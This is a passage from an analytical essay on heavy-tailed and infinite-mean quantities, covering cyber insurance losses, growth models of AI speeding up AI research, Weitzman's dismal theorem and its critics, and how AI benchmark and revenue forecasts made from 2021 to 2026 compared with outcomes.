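Losses provide the strongest evidence for infinite variance of any quantity close to AI, although nearly all of it concerns computer crime and outages.

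The largest sample comes from the French gendarmerie, which polices rural areas and small towns. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied 60,985 complaints that reported a financial loss. They fitted a log-normal to ordinary losses and a power-law tail to the largest ones, using an algorithm that set the boundary at about €10,000. The tail index was 1.24, with a 95% range of 1.21 to 1.26, which implies infinite variance but a finite mean. Dacorogna and colleagues stress the finite mean because insurers need one to set a price.

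With more than 2,000 losses in the tail, the index's distance from 2 is far too large to be due to chance. Its distance from 1 is less certain. Two other methods, including the Hill estimator, gave indices of 1.02 and 1.04 for the same tail. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their own figure because the curves from the other two methods overstate the largest losses.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, most of them at American organisations. Only 3,792 events had both a recorded loss and the company details the study needed. Hill estimates of the tail index were mostly below 0.5 across all event types and industries, and Malavasi and colleagues conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean.

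A log-normal distribution can produce estimates that low. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits one to cyber losses and finds a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, which is higher than 90% of all losses. On a very large sample from that distribution, the Hill estimator would give a tail index of 0.39 for the top half of losses, 0.53 for the top quarter and 0.66 for the top tenth. All three imply an infinite mean, although the distribution's mean and variance are finite.

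Even with finite moments, the mean loss would be hard to estimate. The standard deviation of that log-normal is about 156 times its mean, so an insurer who averaged 3,792 independent losses from it would get an estimate with a standard error two and a half times the true mean.

Insurers worry most about events that hit many customers at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko et al., 2026) uses a language model to identify more than 150 such events in insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. It ranks the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year, and estimates a tail index of 0.74. A power law passes the goodness-of-fit test. A log-normal fits slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The standard error is about 0.06 if all 150 events belong to the tail. If only 30 do, it is 0.14, and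 an index of 1 is within two standard errors of the estimate.

The number of victims is only a proxy for financial loss. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was the costliest event of those years, at $1.7 billion, but ranked third by number of victims. The attack on the software supplier CDK Global, which cost about $1 billion, ranked seventh.

Henderson and colleagues read their results as reassuring. They estimate that an event a hundred times larger than the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, would cost about $200 billion and happen once in 206 years. But that interval is an average over 10,000 refits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few refits with thin tails produce very long intervals and pull the average up. Applying the fitted tail index of 0.74 directly to their estimate of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years gives one event a hundred times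 larger about every 127 years.

The fit also implies that an event ten times as large is 5.5 times rarer. Since it causes ten times the loss, each tenfold step up in size adds 1.8 times as much to the average yearly loss as the step before. The average then depends mostly on events larger than any on record, and on how large an event can get.

Infinite-mean estimates are common in insurance. Chen and Wang list indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures. They also cite a finding that cost overruns on some information technology projects have an index of 1 or less. With an index below 1, diversification increases risk. At 0.74, doubling the number of independent policies multiplies the typical total loss by about 2.5, while premiums only double. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI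 agents could become this heavy-tailed. It finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing. This would happen if the tail were getting heavier, but also if people were trusting AI with more expensive work.

Direct data on AI losses are still too sparse to fit a distribution. The insurer Resilience, in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), attributes none of its losses in the first half of 2026 to attacks specific to AI, such as the misuse of agents. Phishing, transfer fraud and other deception caused 85.3% of those losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience thinks AI has made such deception more convincing, so AI can contribute to losses that insurers don't record as AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-enabled fraud reported in the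 United States in 2025. That total doesn't show whether the money was lost to many small frauds or a few very large ones.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the most detailed public record of AI incidents, an MIT database of 1,498 incidents that raters scored for severity on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The scores rank incidents but do not measure how much more harm one caused than another. An incident with the top rating may have caused twice as much harm as one rated a step lower, or a thousand times as much, and the tail index depends on that ratio.

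## Growth models in which an expected value is infinite

Cyber losses look heavy-tailed because a few recorded cases were enormous. A growth model can give an infinite expected value without any such cases if it divides by a parameter and the forecaster can't rule out a value close to zero.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Economists often model research with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

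Here A is the level of technology, such as the quality of AI software, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra labour buys, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software means more research labour. E then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β.

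The growth rate of A is g = c·A^ε. If ε is zero, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if ε is negative, growth slows down. If ε is positive, every doubling takes less time than the one before. In that case A^(−ε) falls at the constant rate ε·c, so it reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after a time

T = 1/(ε·g),

where g is the growth rate at the start.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and others, which gives ε = 0.39. If software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, g is 0.154 a month and T is about 16.7 months. Chan and others regard the infinity as the point where the equation stops applying, not as a prediction. An earlier failure supports their caution. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population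 and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed with the population still finite.

### A random date with a thin tail

Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h. The time until A becomes infinite, which they call the explosion time, is the sum of infinitely many random waits that get shorter on average. An explosion is certain if ε is positive and impossible otherwise. The table shows their results for ε = 0.39, with the current pace of progress held fixed.

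| Effect of each idea on A | Mean explosion time (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubles | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| ten times better | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Larger ideas make the date of the explosion less certain, but its mean and variance are still finite. The first wait is the longest on average, and the chance that it lasts beyond t falls exponentially with t, so the chance of a very late explosion does too.

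As the explosion approaches, uncertainty about its date doesn't shrink relative to the time left. If each idea doubles A, the remaining time is always 4.2 current doubling times on average, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready must therefore start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. If it waits until the doubling time is 4.5 months, its chance of being ready is below 95%.

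The date has a finite mean in this model, but the level of technology, A, on a given day does not. If there is a 14% chance that A will become infinite within a year, the expected values of A and its logarithm a year from now are both infinite. The median of A is still finite.

### Heavy-tailed ideas

Ideas of very unequal size don't give the explosion time a heavy tail. Li and colleagues prove that it has a finite mean and variance for any distribution of positive idea sizes, as long as the sizes are independent and ε is positive and known. In one of their examples, the sizes have a power-law tail with an index that can be low enough to make the expected size infinite. The explosion time then follows a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. An enormous idea can only bring the explosion forward, and long waits come from the gaps between ideas.

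Older growth models explain where the sizes of ideas come from. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, researchers draw new techniques at random from a Pareto distribution and use the best one found so far. The chance that all N draws are below x is (1 − x^(−α))^N, which is close to e^(−N·x^(−α)), so the best technique improves roughly in proportion to N^(1/α). If the total number of draws doubles every decade, technology improves by a factor of 2^(1/α) in that time, which is a 59% gain at α = 1.5.

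Charles Jones later showed that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail. In his recombination model, a new idea is a combination of existing ingredients, and N ingredients can form 2^N combinations. The best of K draws from a thin-tailed exponential distribution grows only like ln K, but with 2^N draws that is N·ln 2. The best idea therefore grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does.

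The two models produce the same smooth trend but very different individual gains. In Kortum's model, the ratio of a new record to the old one has a Pareto distribution with index α, so its variance is infinite at α = 1.5. In the exponential version of Jones's model, a new record exceeds the old one by an exponentially distributed amount, which has a finite variance and becomes small relative to the level already reached. We therefore can't tell from a long, steady trend in AI whether the next gain has infinite variance.

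Kortum's model also links the tail index to the feedback law. If E^λ new draws arrive per unit of time and A equals N^(1/α), then A grows in proportion to A^(1−α)·E^λ, which is the research equation with β equal to α. The estimate of β = 1.01 would then imply a tail index of 1.01, with infinite variance and a barely finite mean. But Jones's model can fit the same growth data with a thin tail, so the estimate does not show how unequal AI ideas are.

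### When the exponent might be close to zero

Forecasters do not know ε. The explosion time is 1/(ε·g), so it is long when ε is small. If p is the probability density of ε at zero, then for large t

T > t exactly when ε < 1/(g·t),

P(T > t and ε > 0) ≈ p/(g·t).

Dividing by the chance that ε is positive gives the probability of a wait longer than t, given that an explosion happens. This probability follows a power law with a tail index of 1, so the expected wait is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that the result also holds when ideas arrive at random.

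For example, one estimate cited by Chan and others puts the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is positive, between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90% probability. If r is log-normal with that range, the probability of an explosion is 74%. Among cases with an explosion, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the mean is infinite. The wait exceeds five years in 15% of these cases and ten years in 7.4%. If ideas are small and frequent, the median wait over all cases, including the 26% with no explosion, is about 27 months.

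At a tail index of 1, the average grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff, the longest wait the forecaster allows. In the same example, every tenfold increase in the cutoff adds about 20 months to the average.

More precise estimates of ε greatly reduce the practical effect of the infinite mean. Suppose the estimate is 0.39 with a normal error. With a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 2% chance that an explosion, if it happens, takes more than ten years, and each tenfold increase in the cutoff adds about four and a half months to the mean. With a standard error of 0.1, the chance is about 0.03%, and each tenfold increase adds about a day. The mean is still infinite because the density at zero is positive, but the effect on a forecast is negligible. By contrast, if film revenues had a tail index of 1.5, their variance would be infinite even if we knew the index exactly.

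Current estimates are far from precise enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. Acceleration sustains itself only if both that share and the research output AI gets from a given amount of computing power grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns on computing efficiency, which correspond to r, at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. An acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations. With r at 1.07 and β and g unchanged, Li and colleagues' formula puts the explosion more than seven years away instead of 16.7 months.

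Research can reduce this uncertainty. In Tadepalli's model, learning the pace of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Existing estimates of the pace of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

### How soon an observer could tell

Watching for acceleration is one way to learn about ε. It took months of later results to build the evidence that capability gains have sped up. Li and colleagues ask how quickly an observer could detect acceleration under ideal conditions. The observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how fast that rate would rise if progress were accelerating. The observer must decide once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

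| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Average time taken (months) | Improvement in A by then | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10.1 |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.6 |
| doubles | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.7 |
| ten times better | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.3 |

The observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but almost too late to use the information if it comes in a few large ones.

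The number of ideas needed grows like ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h) is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate per idea. Evidence builds up quickly because later ideas differ more from the steady pattern than earlier ones. But if the observer knows only that ε might be positive, no fixed number of ideas is enough, because ε could be too small to distinguish from steady growth with that many. The values of ε that make the expected wait infinite are therefore the hardest to rule out with early data. Real observers also see model releases and benchmark scores rather than individual ideas.

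### The dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument about infinite expected values more than a decade earlier. In a simple climate model, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 1.2/(1 − f) °C, where f measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. The formula has the same shape as 1/(ε·g), so uncertainty about f near 1 produces a long tail of very high temperatures. Weitzman (2009) calculates in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that adding only 0.067 to f, to account for carbon that warming releases from soils, raises 7 °C of warming to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C.

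Weitzman's main result, which he calls the dismal theorem, concerns the value of preventing such outcomes. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If consumption is C, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected value of an extra unit is then

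e^(−η·m + η²·s²/2),

which is finite for any known s but grows extremely fast as s rises.

Now suppose that economists do not know s and must estimate it from n observations. In Weitzman's set-up, the probability that s is very large falls only as a power of s, while the expression above grows exponentially in s², so the expression's average over all possible values of s is infinite. With more data, the probability falls as a higher power of s, but the average is still infinite for every finite n. Taken literally, the result means that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the risk.

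An expected value can be infinite even when log consumption has finite variance. When s is unknown, log consumption follows a Student's t-distribution, which, with a few dozen observations, has finite variance and looks almost normal. The infinity appears only after converting log consumption back into consumption, as it did for time horizons when log-gains had a power-law tail.

Weitzman knew that losses in a real economy must be limited, so he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid death. If avoiding death is worth 100 times a person's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times, about 0.1%. With a minimum, the expected value is finite and converges to the right answer as data accumulate. But the amount of data needed depends on the minimum, which nobody knows how to choose.

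### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs two extreme assumptions, that the uncertain parameter has no upper limit and that the value of the last unit of consumption rises without limit. Against the first, Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that warming from doubled carbon dioxide cannot exceed about 12 °C. Under the second, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

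Nordhaus also estimated how heavy the tail of economic disasters is. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, falls in output of at least 15% followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. For the most severe collapses, the estimated exponent was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. He concludes that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, a higher level of risk aversion than economists normally observe.

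That margin is smaller than Nordhaus suggests. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of normal is proportional to x^k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite only when k is above η. Nordhaus sets the limit on η at k + 1 because his formula uses the exponent of the density, while his data give the exponent of the tail probability. With the estimate of k for the worst collapses, the limit is about 2.4, and economists commonly use values of η from 1.5 to 4. The historical record makes an infinite expected loss doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

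Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects more simply that the value of an extra unit of consumption may be huge but can't be infinite. He compares an exponential distribution for future warming with a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, with α = 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5 °C. He assumes that warming of W degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + W) of its normal level and that η is 2. Without a limit on the value of an extra unit, its expected value is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. The table applies his formulas when the value of an extra unit stops rising at a chosen level of warming.

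| Warming at which the value stops rising | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63 |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for preventing warming, because it puts more weight on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine policy. He adds that climate change is only one possible catastrophe. If there were twelve, and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one alone, they could not pay 120% to avoid them all. Nordhaus's list of other possible catastrophes includes asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

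The same table also supports Weitzman's side. Under the heavy tail, the expected value depends almost entirely on where the limit is, while under the thin tail the limit hardly matters once it is above 10 °C. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) declines to defend the particular mathematics and makes a more modest claim, that past data describe the middle of a distribution fairly well and its extremes badly. Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but removing it leaves a finite number that a cost-benefit analyst still can't calculate with confidence.

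### What a ceiling on AI growth changes

Physical limits would eventually stop the growth of AI software. Li and colleagues show that if the arrival rate of ideas levels off, A never becomes infinite. In their model, a fixed delay between finding an idea and using it also keeps A finite, even if the arrival rate never levels off. Growth is still very fast in that case, and with a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

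The infinite expected wait disappears as soon as a forecaster asks about a finite level instead of infinity. Under the feedback law, the time for A to grow by a factor of M is

(1 − M^(−ε))/(ε·g).

At ε = 0.39, a thousandfold improvement takes 15.5 months, about a month less than the model takes to reach infinite capability. As ε falls towards zero, the time to infinite capability grows without limit, but the time to a thousandfold improvement approaches 45 months. At ε = −0.39, a thousandfold improvement takes 19 years. Since λ is positive, ε can't be below −β, so the wait for a thousandfold improvement can't exceed about 570 years. The mean wait is therefore finite whatever the forecaster believes about ε, provided that the ceiling is higher than a thousandfold.

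A ceiling on technology makes its expected level finite, but that level depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Suppose each idea doubles A, and growth follows the model up to the ceiling and then stops. The chance of reaching the ceiling within a year is at least 14%. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, the expected level in a year is therefore at least 140,000 times today's. If it is a billion times, the expected level is at least 140 million times today's. The median is about 16 times today's level in both cases.

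## How AI forecasts have missed, and methods that do without a variance

Since 2021, forecasters have published enough dated predictions about AI to allow a rough check of their errors. They may have missed because a few gains were enormous or because they misjudged the trend.

### A contest that began in 2021

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. The MMLU result was also far out in the tail of their distributions.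 Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and resistance to deliberately altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) discuss such close calls in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They prefer forecasts that give a probability for every date, because with a single cut-off date, a near miss counts the same as a complete one.

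Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One of them, Eli Lifland, commented that he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several distributions, but that 50.3% would probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had no such limit. Its forecast for 2026, four years later, gave about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%.

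The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, and the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Forecasts on Hypermind were again far too low for MMLU. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on general questions) initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, but models reached 69.6% by June 2023.

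The two years can be compared using the odds of a right answer, meaning right answers per wrong one. The 2021 forecast implied that the odds on MATH would double in a year. They rose 13.7-fold, then 2.3-fold the following year. After the jump, progress continued from a much higher level at roughly the expected pace, as it would if the jump were a rare draw from an unchanged process.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

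Misses in 2025 and 2026 look different. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, many from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. The median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

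Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Todd's median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Todd also underestimated how much scores rise under steady progress, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

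AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 that is a fairer test, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish than most. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but their forecast for AI revenue was only about half the actual figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

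The table combines the three sets. The two forecasts marked with an asterisk are Todd's own, and they were above those of most forecasters.

| Forecast made | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
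| About start of 2025 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| About start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software fixes), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| About start of 2025 | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| About start of 2025 | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| About start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| About start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
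| 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026* | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026* | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 2025 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 |
| 2025 | Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

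### What the side of a miss shows

Thirteen of the fifteen outcomes were above the forecast. Outcomes land above a correct median half the time, however heavy the tail, because the tail affects how far they fall from the median but not on which side. If all fifteen forecasts had been correct medians and the outcomes independent, the chance of thirteen or more landing above them would have been about 1 in 270.

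If gains follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the next gain exceeds the average of the last ten only about 30% of the time. People who averaged past gains would therefore mostly have forecast too much progress, with an occasional huge underestimate. A record of steady underestimates suggests that the error came from assuming the wrong trend rather than from heavy tails.

But the fifteen outcomes are not independent. A single advance in training methods can raise scores on every benchmark at once, and a forecaster who gives the slow and fast trends equal chances and reports the midpoint will be too low on every question if the fast trend occurs. The table is therefore closer to three observations than to fifteen. In the 2021 set, the count depends partly on Minerva's release date. In the set from the start of 2025, two of the five outcomes above the median exceeded it by less than 3%.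 Only the last set is clearly one-sided, and Todd scored it before the year ended, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low but not yet too high.

Some lists of predictions can't be used for this test because their predictions can miss in only one direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records well-known public claims, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Four of the five settled by September 2026 were wrong, and all four expected progress to be faster than it was. But a claim that something will happen by a certain date can be wrong only in that way. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions of things AI would not do that year, which can fail only by expecting progress to be too slow. At least one had failed by mid-August, after Claude models finished two Pokémon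 games.

### Quantiles and exceedance probabilities

A forecaster who can't trust the variance can report quantiles instead. The steps are to choose some levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, to name the value that the outcome has that chance of falling below, and to score each value with the quantile loss. For level q, forecast x and outcome y, the loss is

q·(y − x) if y is at or above x, and

(1 − q)·(x − y) if y is below x.

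At q = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the distance between forecast and outcome. At q = 0.9, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which it falls short, so the best forecast is the value that outcomes exceed one time in ten.

Quantile loss can compare two forecasters fairly even if the quantity has no finite mean. For example, the survey's median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, and a better starting figure would have made it $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the higher forecast has a quantile loss 1.6 smaller. The difference would still have been 1.6 if revenue had been $300 billion. Under squared error, the difference would have been 82 at $30.4 billion and 1,807 at $300 billion, so one extreme outcome could determine which forecaster scores better over many questions.

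An exceedance forecast gives the probability p that an outcome will pass a threshold by a given date, as De Vany and Walls's hit probabilities did for films. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

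The Brier score hardly differs between forecasts of a rare event, even when one probability is ten times the other. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, −ln p, is 4.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second.

### Logarithms, stable errors and scenarios

Regression on logarithms fits a least-squares line to the logarithm of past values, extends it, and converts the result back. If the errors around the line are normal with standard deviation s, the converted forecast is the median of the future value, so it underestimates the mean, which is e^(s²/2) times higher. The mean is 5% higher than the median at s = 0.3 and 50% higher at s = 0.9.

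Multiplying by e^(s²/2) removes the bias only when the forecaster knows s. If s is estimated from a few observations, the logarithm follows a Student's t-distribution and the converted value has an infinite mean, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Even when s is known, the mean can be infinite if the errors are not normal. For example, it is infinite when log-gains are exponential with a mean of 1 or more.

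Stable regression, which Walls used for films, fits a line as least squares does but lets the errors follow a stable distribution, so extreme observations have less influence. If α is above 1, the line gives the mean. The method needs far more data than most AI series have, because it estimates at least two extra parameters that depend mostly on extreme observations.

Scenario mixtures suit a forecaster who, like Todd in 2025, sees two plausible trends. The forecaster gives each trend its own distribution and a weight, then averages the probabilities of exceeding a given level, not the central forecasts. Suppose a slow trend doubles some measure in a year and a fast one multiplies it by eight. Both are equally likely, and each has a log error of 0.3. The midpoint on a log scale is a fourfold rise, but the chance of a rise between threefold and 5.3-fold is only 9%. The chance of more than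 a sixfold rise is 42%.

The weights can also change as evidence arrives. If the measure rises 1.6-fold in the first three months, the fast trend's probability goes from 50% to 87%, assuming the variance of the errors grows in proportion to time. A single forecast halfway between the trends can't be updated this way.

| Method | What it gives | Is a finite mean necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles with quantile loss | chosen points of the distribution | no |
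| Exceedance probabilities | chance of passing a threshold | no |
| Regression on logarithms | median of the future value | not for the median, but the logarithms need a finite variance |
| Stable regression | centre of the distribution | yes, if the forecaster reads the line as a mean |
| Scenario mixture | a whole distribution | only for its mean, which is infinite if any scenario's is |

### Six gains, three forecasts

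Steinhardt and Epoch AI reported scores that give six benchmark gains, each over roughly one year. Measuring each gain as the factor by which the odds of a right answer grew removes the 100% ceiling, so the gains could have infinite variance.

| Benchmark and period | Start | End | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 1.7 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 40.7% | 2.2 |
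| MATH, 2022–23 | 50.3% | 69.6% | 2.3 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 8.2 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 82% | 8.5 |
| MATH, 2021–22 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 13.7 |

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 used these gains to estimate the chance that the odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath would rise more than 20-fold over the next year, to a score above about 93%.

The mean of the six gains is 6.1 and the standard deviation is 4.8. A normal distribution with these values gives a 90% range of −1.9 to 14.0 and about a one in 500 chance of a gain above 20. The low end of the range is meaningless because odds can't be multiplied by a negative number.

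Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 4.4, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 19. The chance of a gain above 20 is 4.6%, or about 9% after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the average and spread from only six gains.

The exceedance method can start without assuming a distribution. If the six past gains and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next one has a one in seven chance of being the largest, so the chance that it exceeds 13.7, the largest so far, is 14%. To estimate the chance of a gain above 20, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail. The Hill estimator gives a tail index of 3.6 from the two largest gains, which puts that chance at 4%, and 0.7 from the three largest, which puts it at 11%.

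| Method | Central forecast for the odds | Implied FrontierMath score | Chance of more than 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with normal error bars | 6.1-fold | 81% | 0.2% |
| Average of logarithms | 4.4-fold | 75% | 5% to 9% |
| Exceedance | between 2.3-fold and 8.2-fold | 61% to 85% | 4% to 11% |

The odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath rose 22.8-fold in about nine months, bringing the score to 94%. All the central forecasts were too low. The log and exceedance methods treated such a gain as unlikely but possible, whereas the normal error bars almost ruled it out. The mean forecast came closer than the log forecast only because it was higher.

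The log and exceedance forecasts differ from each other by less than either one shifts when the data change slightly. The 24% starting score for FrontierMath includes OpenAI's o3 model, and without o3 the score was 2%. Starting from 2%, the 2025 gain is 34-fold, which raises the mean of the six gains from 6.1 to 11.3 and the log forecast from 4.4 to 7.0. The six gains also come from a mix of easy and hard tests, and two are from the same benchmark, so the assumption that they are independent draws from one distribution is rough.

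### The dispute over single-number forecasts

In 2020 statisticians argued over whether anyone should forecast a heavy-tailed quantity with a single number, using COVID-19 as their example. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner listed large errors in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but had about 18,600 patients in hospital on 10 April.

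Taleb and colleagues replied that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true. They estimate that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, which would leave no finite mean to forecast, and they argue that one correct number would not validate a model. They also argue that a forecast can't fairly be judged by whether it came true if it led people to act.

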